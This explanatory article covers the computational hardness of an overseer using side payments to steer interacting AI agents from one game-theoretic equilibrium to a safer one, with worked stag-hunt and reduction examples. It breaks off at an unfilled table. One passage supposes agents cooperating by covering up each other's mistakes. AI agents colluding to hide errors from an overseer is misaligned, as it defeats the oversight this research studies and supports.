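# The computational cost of paying interacting AI agents to move to a safer equilibrium

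## Equilibria, payments and computational hardness

AI agents are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, and most are now built around language models. When several agents share a setting, such as a market or a computer network, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The group can settle into an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no agent gains by leaving on its own, even when a safer equilibrium exists. An outside overseer can try to move the group to the safer one with side payments, which are extra rewards it gives the agents until they change their behaviour.

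Economists and computer scientists studied such payments well before language-model agents existed. In *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a government that subsidises electric cars and charging points to move a whole market away from petrol. They studied how hard it is to compute the cheapest payments that achieve such a move. In the general case, no fast method always finds them unless a widely accepted conjecture in computer science is false. Other models of payment lead to much easier problems.

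### The stag hunt

Game theory represents a situation of this kind as a game, which consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a number (the payoff) that each agent receives for every combination of actions. Saying that an agent "prefers" one outcome to another means only that its payoff is higher in the first. A strategy profile is a combination of actions, one for each agent.

The stag hunt is a standard small example. Its name comes from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can gather food alone. Two agents each either cooperate or play safe, with these payoffs:

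| | The other cooperates | The other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that cooperates gets | 5 | 0 |
| An agent that plays safe gets | 4 | 2 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given the other agents' actions. In the stag hunt, the best response is to match the other agent, since cooperating with a cooperator yields 5 instead of 4 and playing safe against an agent that plays safe yields 2 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria in which neither agent randomises: both cooperate, or both play safe.

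If both agents play safe, each earns 2. Each would earn 5 if both switched to cooperating, but an agent that switches alone earns 0. Even if both know that the better equilibrium exists, each still has to guess what the other will do. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, it earns 5p on average by cooperating and 4p + 2(1 − p) by playing safe. Cooperating is therefore better only when p exceeds two thirds. At even odds, playing safe earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 2.5. Game theorists call joint cooperation the payoff-dominant equilibrium because both agents earn more, and joint safe play the risk-dominant one because playing safe is better for an agent unsure what its partner will do.

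Learning does not reliably move agents out of the worse equilibrium. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, use a stag hunt with these payoffs and note that typical learning algorithms may miss the payoff-dominant equilibrium and usually end at the other one when it is risk-dominant. In their example, agents learn by natural policy gradient, gradually shifting probability towards actions that do better than their current average. The same agents reach joint cooperation when they are given suitable extra rewards from outside.

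In the table, an agent that cooperates against a safe player loses 2, so a side payment of 2 makes it indifferent and anything more makes it prefer to cooperate. Once it cooperates, its partner does best to cooperate too. The overseer can then stop paying, because neither agent gains by switching back alone.

A safer equilibrium is one that the overseer ranks as safer, though the agents' payoffs may favour a different one. This differs from "playing safe" in the stag hunt, which means choosing the action that carries low risk for the agent itself. If cooperating means that two agents check each other's work thoroughly, both the overseer and the agents prefer joint cooperation. The payoffs can be identical when cooperating means covering up each other's mistakes, but the overseer then wants both agents to play safe. Formal models allow for this because they define the goal from the overseer's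 perspective. Huang, Wang and colleagues define the target equilibrium as the one the overseer finds more desirable, and Huang, Thoma and colleagues let the overseer score the agents' final behaviour by any measure, whether or not that behaviour is an equilibrium.

Moving agents to an equilibrium that is worse for them can cost less than moving them to a better one. An agent's payoff falls from 5 to 4 if it alone abandons joint cooperation, so a payment of 1 is enough to make it switch, and its partner then does best to play safe too. Both end with 3 less than they had, and the overseer has paid half of what the opposite move would cost. The payment only has to cover the loss from moving first, regardless of the gap between the two equilibria.

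### One agent facing three others

The cheapest payment is obvious with two agents, but not once the overseer can choose whom to pay. Suppose a central agent plays the stag hunt with three identical agents at the same time and must use the same action against all of them. Its payoff is the sum over the three pairings, while each of the others plays only with the central agent and earns the payoff from that pairing. This is the smallest interesting case of the structure that Huang, Wang and colleagues study, in which one "row player" faces any number of "column players". They suggest that this structure captures many monopolistic markets and the way governments regulate markets.

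| Others that cooperate | Central agent cooperates | Central agent plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 |

The others always do best to match the central agent, so the only equilibria are again the two uniform ones. From the equilibrium in which all four play safe, the overseer could pay the central agent 6 to cooperate and let the others follow. It could instead pay some of the others first. Each of them needs 2 to cooperate against a safe central agent, and each one that cooperates reduces the payment the central agent needs. Paying one of them costs 2 and leaves the central agent needing 3, for a total of 5. Paying two costs 4, and the central agent then needs no payment because both of its actions give it 10. Paying all three costs 6. The cheapest plan is therefore to pay two of the three, which is hard to guess without calculating the totals.

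These totals count each payment once. If every agent reconsiders its action in every round, the overseer has to pay the same two agents for a second round while the central agent moves, and the total is 8. Like the model of Huang, Wang and colleagues, the plan also assumes that an indifferent agent chooses the action the overseer prefers. An overseer unwilling to rely on this would pay slightly more.

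A person can check four plans by hand, but the number of possibilities rises steeply with the number of agents and actions. With thirty other agents and thirty actions available to each, there are about 59 quadrillion ways to divide those agents among the actions, even if the overseer counts only how many agents take each action. A transition path, the sequence of strategy profiles from the starting equilibrium to the target, may pass through several of these divisions.

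### Existence, computation and response

Steering agents with payments raises three questions: whether a cheap payment scheme exists, whether the overseer can compute it, and whether the agents will respond to it as planned. The answer can be yes to one and no to another, although discussions of steering easily conflate the three.

Whether a cheap scheme exists depends only on the payoffs. The two-agent stag hunt has one, at a price of 2. If a lone cooperator lost 100 instead of getting 0, the price would be 102, and no search algorithm could lower it. With an unlimited budget and agents that follow their best responses, some scheme always exists, because the overseer can compensate every agent at once for its whole loss. In the four-agent game, that means paying 6 to the central agent and 2 to each of the others, 12 in all, which anyone who knows the payoffs can calculate quickly.

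The computational problem is therefore to find a payment plan within budget when the overseer cannot afford the crude scheme. With a budget of 8 in the four-agent game, for example, the overseer has to find the better plan. In a large game, a plan within budget may exist even though no fast method is guaranteed to find it. The hardness theorems are about this problem, and they assume that the overseer knows every payoff.

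A payment scheme that is correct in theory can fail if the agents do not choose best responses, or if they learn in a way the overseer did not foresee. Huang, Thoma and colleagues first give conditions under which some steering strategy brings the agents close to the goal, then design algorithms to find one. Throughout, they let the overseer be unsure which learning rule the agents follow. The overseer gets a single run with the real agents and cannot reset them. They make the generous assumption that it has a finite list of candidate learning rules that is certain to contain the true one, and a simulator for each rule. Even so, solving the problem exactly can be difficult when the list is long, so they turn to approximate methods.

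### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution behind a "yes" answer. In the model of Huang, Wang and colleagues, the problem of deciding whether there is a transition path that costs at most T is in NP, because the overseer can check a given path just by adding up the payments.

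Checking a solution to a problem may be much easier than finding one. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find such a group significantly faster than trying all the possible groups. Tens of thousands of other problems, including colouring a map with three colours, are equivalent to this one in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

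A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also in NP. To prove a new problem hard, a researcher shows how to rewrite every instance of a known hard problem as an instance of the new one. Huang, Wang and colleagues used this method to prove that deciding whether the overseer can move the group at zero cost is NP-complete.

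If the exact optimum is too hard to compute, an overseer might accept a cost close to it. Closeness is commonly measured in two ways. A multiplicative approximation guarantees a cost of at most some factor times the optimum. With a factor of 1.1 and an optimum of 100, the overseer never pays more than 110. An additive approximation guarantees a cost of at most a stated amount above the optimum. An additive error of 10 is trivial if the optimum is 10,000, but it makes the guarantee nearly useless if the optimum is 4.

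APX-hardness limits multiplicative guarantees. If a minimisation problem is APX-hard, then, unless P = NP, there is some factor above 1 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, so the overseer cannot get as close to the optimum as it likes by accepting a longer but still polynomial running time. APX-hardness alone does not rule out guaranteeing a larger factor, such as 2. Payments are harder to approximate than this implies, because the minimum payment can be zero and any multiple of zero is zero. An algorithm with any multiplicative guarantee would therefore have to identify exactly the cases that need no payment, which is the same NP-complete problem as before. This argument does not rule out additive guarantees.

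A problem that is hard in general can also be manageable when one parameter stays small. "Polynomial for each fixed value of a parameter" (or slicewise polynomial) means that once the parameter is fixed, the running time is a fixed power of the size of the rest of the input, though the power may depend on the parameter. For example, suppose the running time grows as n^(2k), where k is the number of agents around the central one and n is the number of actions each of them has. With ten actions each, three agents require a million steps, which a laptop handles at once, while thirty agents require 10^60, which no computer will ever finish. The running time is polynomial for fixed k in both cases, so such a result is useful mainly when the parameter is small.

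### An unproved conjecture and the worst case

Every claim in this field that no fast method exists depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. On 3 December 2026, Computational Complexity published a statement by Fortnow that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. The theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent.

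In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a result easily confused with P ≠ NP. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP. They classify families of polynomials by how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute them, and the proofs show that the permanent of a matrix cannot be computed in a polynomial number of these steps. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains why this leaves P versus NP open. Circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so a program might efficiently compute something that these circuits cannot. The hardness of finding payments concerns ordinary programs, so the new theorem does not make it unconditional.

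Hardness is also a worst-case claim. It rules out a method that is fast and correct on every possible game, but not methods that are fast on most games, or on all the games an overseer will ever meet. Fortnow remarks in the same December post that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers that work well on the problems people care about. Conversely, P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

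NP-hardness also does not mean that the time needed must grow exponentially. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarises that hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, as the claim that the worst-case time for Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true) is exponential. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reported that the algorithm's running time on the standard version of the problem grows roughly as exp(n/√log n) for n variables. This is slower growth than any true exponential but still far from polynomial, so the refutation does not affect results that assume only P ≠ NP.

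The new algorithm has no practical effect for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory. Most existing solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which records the reason for each dead end to avoid repeating it. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this technique. An overseer can translate its payment problem into a logical formula and give it to such a solver, with a fair chance of getting an exact answer but no guarantee of getting one in time.

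## Paying agents step by step along a path

The hardness results for payments come from one model, which Huang, Wang and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2024. The four-agent stag hunt is a small instance of it. In general, the central agent has m actions, and each of the k outer agents around it has n actions. When the central agent plays r and an outer agent plays c, the central agent earns R(r, c) from that pairing and the outer agent earns C(r, c). The outer agents are identical, and no agent randomises.

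Play starts at a Nash equilibrium and proceeds in rounds. In each round, all the agents act at once, each choosing its best response to the previous round's actions. The agents are myopic, meaning that they don't predict the others' next actions or consider later rounds. They therefore never hold out for a larger payment, as agents that look ahead might.

If the overseer wants an agent to do something other than its best response, it pays exactly what the agent gives up. Suppose that in the last round the central agent played r and the outer agents played c₁, …, cₖ. To make the central agent play r′ next, the overseer pays

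max over all actions a of [R(a, c₁) + … + R(a, cₖ)] − [R(r′, c₁) + … + R(r′, cₖ)].

To make the outer agents play c₁′, …, cₖ′ next, it pays them, in total,

k × [max over all actions a of C(r, a)] − [C(r, c₁′) + … + C(r, cₖ′)].

In both formulas, the first term is what the agents would earn from their best responses, and the second is what they would earn from the actions the overseer wants. The overseer pays nothing for an action that is already a best response, even if another action is equally good. The cost of a transition path is the sum of both payments over all its rounds. The transition problem is to find the cheapest path from the starting equilibrium to the target.

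The minimum payment is the same in one-shot games. In *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (2014), a central authority pays players to stay at an outcome with high total welfare. The smallest payment that keeps a player there equals what the player would gain by switching to its best response. The outcome need not be an equilibrium, and if it isn't, players stay only because they are paid. The target of a transition is an equilibrium, so the overseer can stop paying once the agents arrive.

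### Two plans for the stag hunt

The formulas give a total of 12 for moving everyone in the stag hunt from safe play to cooperation in a single round, with 6 − 0 for the central agent and 3 × 2 − 0 for the three outer agents.

This payment covers a loss that no agent actually suffers. In the round when all four cooperate, the central agent earns 15 and each outer agent earns 5. The overseer must still pay, because myopic agents judge the move by what the others did in the previous round, when everyone played safe. Promising to compensate an agent only if the others fail to move could avoid some of these payments, but the model doesn't include such promises.

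A slower plan costs 8. The overseer pays two of the outer agents to cooperate for two rounds:

| Round | Central agent | Outer agents | Paid to central agent | Paid to outer agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Safe | Safe, safe, safe | – | – |
| 1 | Safe | Cooperate, cooperate, safe | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate, safe | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate, cooperate | 0 | 0 |

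In round 2 the central agent responds to two cooperators and one safe player. Both of its actions would earn 10, and the model breaks the tie in the overseer's favor, so the agent cooperates. The outer agents are still responding to the central agent's safe play in round 1, so the two cooperators must each be paid 2 again. In round 3 the outer agents all respond to the central agent's cooperation, and each does best by cooperating too. The central agent faces the same tie and keeps cooperating.

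If the overseer stopped after the first payment of 4, the central agent and the outer agents would never cooperate in the same round. In round 2 the central agent would start to cooperate, but the outer agents would go back to playing safe. In round 3 the central agent would return to playing safe while all three outer agents cooperated, and they would keep alternating this way indefinitely.

The second payment is needed because each side responds only to what the other did one round earlier. Simultaneous play therefore consists of two interleaved chains of responses, and the overseer has to bring both to the target. Huang, Wang and colleagues prove that the cheapest path always costs exactly twice as much as the cheapest single chain. The stag hunt totals that count each payment once (6, 5, 4 and 6 for paying none, one, two or three of the outer agents first) are the costs of single chains.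 The corresponding paths cost 12, 10, 8 and 12, so the minimum is 8.

The doubling and the endless swapping in the stag hunt both depend on all agents revising their choices at once. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) lets agents revise in any order and adds the incentive to selected agents' payoffs. It proves that if a coordinating population is at equilibrium when the overseer starts offering incentives for an option, no agent then switches away from that option. The population also ends at a single, predictable equilibrium as long as every agent keeps getting turns.

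*Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) calculates how many agents must switch to a different convention by mistake before the rest switch by best response. Suppose that, of ten agents, five "eager" ones prefer the new convention once more than two agents follow it, and five "reluctant" ones prefer it once more than six do. The paper's formula gives a minimum of three mistakes, but whether three are enough depends on who makes them. If two reluctant agents and one eager agent switch by mistake, the other four eager agents follow, bringing the total to seven, and the last three reluctant agents then switch too. If three eager agents make the mistakes, the other two eager agents follow and the process stops at five. The calculation lets the reluctant agents keep their mistaken choice while the eager ones respond, but in the model with simultaneous rounds,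 an overseer would have to pay the reluctant agents to keep it.

### Why free paths are hard to find

In the stag hunt, the overseer always has to pay something. Some other games have paths that cost nothing, because at every step the actions the overseer wants are already best responses. Huang, Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game has such a path is NP-complete.

Their proof starts from the exact cover problem, which Richard Karp showed to be NP-complete in 1972. The input is 3s elements and a list of sets, each containing three of them. The problem is to decide whether some s of the sets together contain every element exactly once. With six elements, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} form an exact cover, but {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} do not, because they contain 3 twice and miss 6.

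The proof turns any such list into a payment problem with s outer agents. Each outer agent can choose "start", "finish" or any set on the list. The central agent can choose "start", "finish" or any element. With six elements there are two outer agents, and the central agent earns the following from each pairing:

| Central agent's action | Outer agent at start | Outer agent on a set | Outer agent at finish |
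|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| An element | 0 | 1 if the set contains it, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Finish | −2 | ½ | 1 |

For larger collections, −s replaces −2 and 1/s replaces ½. An outer agent earns 1 if both it and the central agent are at finish or if neither is, and 0 otherwise. The overseer wants to move the group from the equilibrium where everyone plays start to the one where everyone plays finish.

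When the list is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, the overseer can do this for nothing:

1. One outer agent moves to each set. Both earn 1 before and after, so neither needs a payment.
2. The central agent now compares its actions. Each element lies in exactly one of the chosen sets and would earn it 1. Finish would earn it ½ from each pairing, also 1 in total, so it moves to finish for free while the outer agents stay on their sets.
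3. The outer agents follow, because finish now earns them 1 and everything else earns them 0. The central agent stays at finish, since the tie from the previous round still holds.

When the list is {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, the second step fails. With one outer agent on each set, the central agent would earn 2 by choosing element 3 and only 1 by choosing finish. The overseer has to pay it 1 to move to finish and another 1 to stay there while the outer agents follow, so this path costs 2. Putting both outer agents on the same set leaves the same gap, because the central agent would earn 2 from any element of that set. The overseer could instead pay one outer agent to go to finish early, but that agent would give up 1 in each of two rounds, so this also costs 2. Leaving an outer agent at start is no cheaper, because the central agent loses 2 at finish for each outer agent still at start, so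 the minimum cost is 2.

The same reasoning works for any number of elements. On a free path, no outer agent can go to finish before the central agent does, because it would lose 1. The central agent will not go to finish while any outer agent is at start. So just before the central agent moves, all s outer agents are on sets, and finish would earn it s × 1/s = 1. It moves there without payment only if no element would earn it more than 1, so no element can lie in two of the chosen sets. The s sets have 3s places between them, so they contain each of the 3s elements exactly once. A free path therefore exists if and only if the list contains an exact cover, and a fast method for detecting whether a free path exists would also solve exact cover quickly.

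NP-completeness also requires that someone can check a proposed path quickly. A path with too many steps would take too long to read, but Huang, Wang and colleagues show that there is always a cheapest path with at most 2m − 1 steps. The stag hunt, with m = 2, needs the full three steps.

Choosing the sets is the hard part. With 60 elements, 100 sets and 20 outer agents, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 different sets. The numbers of central-agent actions, outer agents and outer-agent actions all grow with the collection, which matters because the problem becomes tractable if either k or n stays fixed. A model that allows several central agents, or outer agents with different payoffs, is at least as hard because it includes these games as special cases.

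### Why no multiplicative guarantee is possible

An algorithm that guarantees a payment within some factor of the minimum would have to return a free path whenever the list contains an exact cover, because the minimum is then zero and any multiple of zero is zero. We could therefore use it to decide whether a list contains an exact cover, which no fast algorithm can do unless P = NP. This rules out every finite factor, including those that grow with the size of the game.

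Huang, Wang and colleagues state this result in a corollary, although their abstract mentions only the weaker property of APX-hardness.

The argument does not extend to additive guarantees in general. An algorithm that may overspend by 3 can return a path costing 2 in both six-element games, so its output need not show which game has a free path. An algorithm with an additive error below 2 would show this, because the minimum cost in these games is either 0 or at least 2. If the list has no exact cover and every outer agent is on a set, some element lies in at least two of the chosen sets, and the central agent must be paid at least 1. Leaving an outer agent at start, or moving one to finish early, also costs at least 1. Simultaneous play doubles these payments, so the total is at least 2.

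The figure of 2 also depends on the units. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 raises the gap to 2,000 without making the problem any easier, so no fast algorithm can guarantee an additive error of 100 for every game. Any additive error that a fast algorithm can guarantee must grow with the payoffs. An overseer with a large budget may accept an error that is small compared with the sums at stake, but such a guarantee is of little use to one that hopes to pay nothing.

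### How much depends on exact ties

A path can be free only if some payoffs are exactly tied. If every agent strictly prefers its starting action, the first agent to leave must be paid, so the answer to the zero-cost question is always no. Real payoffs rarely tie exactly, so the hardness result might seem to apply only to rare cases.

The difficulty remains even when no agent is indifferent at the start. If every agent in the six-element games earns an extra 0.01 per pairing from its starting action, each strictly prefers to stay. With {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, the overseer then has to pay each outer agent 0.01 in two successive rounds, for a total of 0.04. With {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, the minimum rises from 2 to 2.04. The ratio between the two costs is now 51 instead of infinite, but an algorithm that guaranteed a payment within any smaller factor of the minimum would still have to distinguish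 the two games.

In larger games the bonus has to be smaller to keep the ratio high, because the overseer pays it to every outer agent. With a thousand outer agents, a bonus of 0.0001 brings the cost to 0.2 when an exact cover exists, compared with more than 2 when none does. This gap rules out a guarantee of paying at most ten times the minimum. The claim that the overseer cannot recognise free paths therefore depends on ties, but an overseer that pays a little at every step still cannot easily tell very cheap games from much more expensive ones.

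### Hardness with only two central actions

In the exact-cover games, the central agent has more actions than there are elements. Huang, Wang and colleagues give a second proof, which shows that the problem remains NP-complete even when the central agent has only two actions. This proof uses the knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to choose items that reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Their version requires exactly k items and allows repeats, and they first prove that it is NP-hard.

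Each action the overseer might request from an outer agent has a price, equal to what the agent gives up by taking it, and affects how willing the central agent is to move. The overseer wants a combination of actions with a low total price that leaves the central agent willing to move. In the proof, an item with a high value becomes an action with a low price, and an item's weight becomes the amount by which the action discourages the central agent from moving.

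Suppose item A has weight 3 and value 4, item B has weight 2 and value 3, and the task is to choose two items with a total weight of at most 5 and a total value of at least 7. The only solution is one of each, because two As weigh 6 and two Bs are worth only 6.

The corresponding game has three outer agents, one more than the number of items. The central agent earns 0 if it stays. If it moves, it loses 3 for each outer agent on A and 2 for each on B. Outer agents can also play the counterweight, an action that adds 5 to what the central agent earns by moving. A very large penalty prevents the central agent from moving while any outer agent is still at its starting action. While the central agent stays, an outer agent earns 0.007 from its starting action, 0.004 from A, 0.003 from B and −0.014 from the counterweight. It therefore needs payments of 0.003 for A, 0.004 for B and 0.021 for the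 counterweight.

The overseer puts one outer agent on the counterweight and the other two on items. Once the central agent has moved, all the outer agents go to a final action for free. As before, simultaneous play means paying everything twice:

| Items chosen | Paid to outer agents each time | Paid to central agent each time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.027 | 1 | 2.054 |
| A and B | 0.028 | 0 | 0.056 |
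| B and B | 0.029 | 0 | 0.058 |

Using no counterweight would make the central agent far too expensive to move, and using two would push the outer agents' payments over the budget. Asking whether a path exists that costs at most 0.056 is therefore the same as asking whether the knapsack problem has a solution. (The last step of the Huang, Wang and colleagues proof gives the cost of this path as zero. It should be the budget or less, and the correction leaves the theorem intact.)

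### Does the knapsack proof need precise payoffs?

In the table, the right answer and the nearest wrong one differ by 0.002, in a game where other payoffs are in whole units. Hard knapsack problems involve much longer numbers. Wojtczak (2018) explains in *On Strong NP-Completeness of Rational Problems* that knapsack with whole numbers is only weakly NP-complete, meaning that it is hard when the numbers are very large relative to the rest of the input. When the numbers stay small, an algorithm can solve it quickly by building a table of partial totals.

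The same technique works for payments when the central agent has two actions. The payments to the outer agents add up, and so do their effects on the central agent, so a program can consider the outer agents one at a time and record the lowest total payment for each possible total effect. If there are a thousand outer agents and the central agent's payoffs from each pairing are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the total effect lies between −100,000 and 100,000. The program then updates a table of about 200,000 entries a thousand times, which an ordinary laptop can do. The knapsack proof therefore shows that payments are hard to compute for a two-action central agent only when many digits of its payoffs matter.

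Wojtczak proves that knapsack is strongly NP-complete when weights and values can be fractions, which means that it stays hard even if every numerator and denominator is small. The difficulty comes from combining unlike denominators. Converting 1/7, 1/11 and 1/13 to whole numbers requires multiplying by 1,001, and every new prime denominator increases the multiplier. An overseer could encounter such fractions if it estimated payoffs as success rates over different numbers of trials. It could avoid the difficulty by rounding the central agent's payoffs to the nearest cent and accepting an error of at most a few cents per outer agent. Wojtczak also shows that, even with fractions, fast algorithms can get as close as desired to the best knapsack value.

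Random variation in the numbers also tends to make knapsack easy. Röglin (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization*, lets an adversary choose the values and an interval for each weight, then draws the exact weight at random from that interval. An algorithm has to consider only the selections that no other selection beats on both weight and value. An adversary who also sets the exact weights can make all 2ⁿ selections of n items qualify, for instance by giving the items weights and values of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If each weight lies between 0 and 1 and is drawn from an interval of length 1/φ, the expected number of qualifying selections is at most n²φ + 1. For 100 items and intervals of length 0.01, the bound is about a million, out of roughly 10³⁰ possible selections. Röglin gives a similar bound for problems that allow repeats and restrict the choice to particular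 combinations, as the version with exactly k items does.

When a central agent has many actions, an overseer cannot count on coarse or noisy payoffs to make the cheapest path easy to find, because the exact-cover games stay hard with either. Their payoffs are 0, 1, −1, −s and 1/s, and multiplying them all by s gives whole numbers no larger than s² in size. In the six-element games with the 0.01 bonus, randomly shifting every payoff by up to 0.001 changes the minimum costs of 0.04 and 2.04 by less than 0.02. In larger games of the same kind, the overseer would therefore still have to solve exact cover to know which cost it faced. Röglin uses similar reasoning to show that small random changes do not help with strongly NP-hard problems in a broad class that includes the travelling salesman problem. If the noise is small enough to leave the best solution unchanged, an algorithm that solves the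 noisy version quickly also solves the original.

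## When the cheapest path can be computed

Both hardness proofs use games with many outer agents, each with many actions. Huang, Wang and colleagues show that an overseer can find the cheapest path exactly if there are few outer agents or few actions per agent, using the kind of algorithm that plans a driving route. They also give a fast approximate method that works best for large populations, and an exact method for a particular game played on a line.

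### Few agents or few actions

The exact method builds a graph in which each strategy profile is a node and a directed edge runs from each node to every other. An edge's length is what the overseer must pay to move the agents from one profile to the other in one round. The cheapest transition path is then the shortest path from the starting equilibrium to the target. With m central actions and k outer agents that have n actions each, the graph has m × n^k nodes, and the search takes time proportional to m²n^(2k), roughly the number of edges.

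The stag hunt with three outer agents has only 16 action profiles. A game with ten central actions and ten outer agents with ten actions each has 10^11 profiles and about 10^22 possible transitions between them, far too many to search.

The map shrinks if the overseer counts the outer agents instead of naming them. Because they are identical, every payment depends only on how many of them take each action. With 1,000 outer agents and two actions, the number on the first action can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so there are 1,001 possible arrangements. Three central actions bring the total to 3,003 places and about 9 million roads, which a laptop can search in seconds. (The binomial coefficient printed in the paper would give 500,500 arrangements here. The correct one is n + k − 1 choose n − 1, and the theorem holds with it.)

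| Outer agents | Actions each | Arrangements if named | Arrangements if counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 30 | 10 | 10^30 | 212 million |
| 1,000 | 2 | about 10^301 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 | 3 | about 10^477 | 501,501 |
| 1,000 | 5 | about 10^699 | 42 billion |

Counting removes most of the difficulty of having many agents, but the running time still grows exponentially with the number of actions, n. Huang, Wang and colleagues state it as m²k^(2n).

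The method also needs interchangeable agents. If the 1,000 outer agents came in two kinds of 500 each, with different payoffs, the overseer could count each kind separately and search 753,003 places. If all 1,000 agents had different payoffs, counting would not shrink the search. *Small Representations of Big Kidney Exchange Graphs* (2016) uses a similar idea for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Choosing the best set of swaps is NP-hard in general, but it takes polynomial time if a fixed number of attributes describes every patient and donor. Data from the US-wide exchange could be described with far fewer attributes than the theoretical worst case.

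### Alternating paths

As in the stag hunt, every transition path splits into two interleaved chains, because each side responds only to what the other did one round earlier. One chain starts with the central agent's first action, followed by the outer agents' actions in the next round, and keeps alternating between them. The other starts with the outer agents' first actions and alternates in the same way. Huang, Wang and colleagues call each chain an alternating path.

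The transition's cost is the sum of its two chains' costs, so it is at least twice the cost of the cheapest chain. The overseer can achieve this minimum by using the cheapest chain for both, with one copy running a round behind the other. The later copy waits a round at the start, and the earlier copy waits a round at the end. Waiting is free in both cases because the agents are at an equilibrium.

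This structure also limits the number of rounds. If a central action appeared twice in a chain, the overseer could cut everything between the two appearances without changing the next payment, which depends only on the action just before it. So the cheapest chain needs each central action at most once. With m central actions, the chain has at most 2(m − 1) steps, and the delay between the two copies adds one round. Three central actions therefore require at most five rounds, regardless of the number of outer agents.

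Searching for a chain is also much faster than searching for a full path. The map then needs only one place for each central action and one for each arrangement of the outer agents, with roads only between the two kinds. For 1,000 outer agents with two actions and a central agent with three, the map has 6,006 roads instead of 9 million. With thirty outer agents and ten actions for everyone, it has about 4 billion, which a single computer can still handle. Huang, Wang and colleagues do not include this speedup in the running times they state for the exact methods, but it follows from their result on chains.

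### Linear programs and rounding

When k and n are both large, even the reduced map is too big. Huang, Wang and colleagues then keep only the m central actions as places. The road from central action r to central action r′ stands for a detour through some arrangement of the outer agents. Its length is the cost of paying the outer agents to form that arrangement while the central agent plays r, plus the cost of paying the central agent to respond with r′. The only hard part is finding the cheapest arrangement for every pair of central actions, because the rest is a shortest-route problem on a very small map.

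The method finds approximate ones by linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. Fast algorithms exist for this as long as the variables can be fractions. Here the variables x₁, …, xₙ are the numbers of outer agents on each action. The central agent's payment contains a maximum over all its actions, which is not linear, so the method solves m separate programs. Each assumes that a particular central action z is the best response and minimises

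k × [max over all actions a of C(r, a)] − Σ x_q C(r, q) + Σ x_q [R(z, q) − R(r′, q)],

where the sums run over the outer agents' actions q. The constraints are that no x_q is negative, that they add up to k, and that z really is a best response to them. The method keeps the cheapest of the m solutions.

The solution may assign a fractional number of agents to some actions, so the method rounds every number down and assigns all the leftover agents to one fallback action. This is the action that minimizes the central agent's highest possible payoff from a pairing. The method then calculates the true cost of this arrangement and looks for the shortest route.

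Suppose an overseer wants the central agent in a stag hunt with four outer agents to move from safe play to cooperation. Getting an outer agent to cooperate early costs 2, and the central agent needs no payment once at least 2⅔ of the outer agents cooperate. The linear program assigns 2⅔ agents to cooperation and 1⅓ to safe play, at a cost of 5⅓. Rounding both numbers down leaves one agent unassigned, who gets the fallback action of safe play, so two agents cooperate and two play safe. Two is below the 2⅔ threshold, so the central agent must be paid 2 in addition to the 4 paid to the outer agents. The total is 6, or 12 when everything happens twice.

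The overseer can also tell that 12 is the minimum. No arrangement of whole agents can cost less than the fractional solution, and all payoffs in this game are whole numbers, so no chain can cost less than 6. In general, the fractional solutions give a lower limit on the cost of any path, which the overseer can compare with the cost of the path it has found.

### How good the guarantee is

Huang, Wang and colleagues prove that this method never spends more than 2m(2‖R‖ + ‖C‖) above the minimum, where ‖R‖ and ‖C‖ are the sums of the sizes of all the entries in the two payoff tables. In the stag hunt both sums are 11, so the possible excess is 2 × 2 × (22 + 11) = 132. It doesn't depend on the number of outer agents, because rounding moves fewer than n of them, however many there are. The error per agent therefore shrinks as the population grows:

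| Outer agents | Minimum cost | Cost of moving everyone at once | 132 as a share of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
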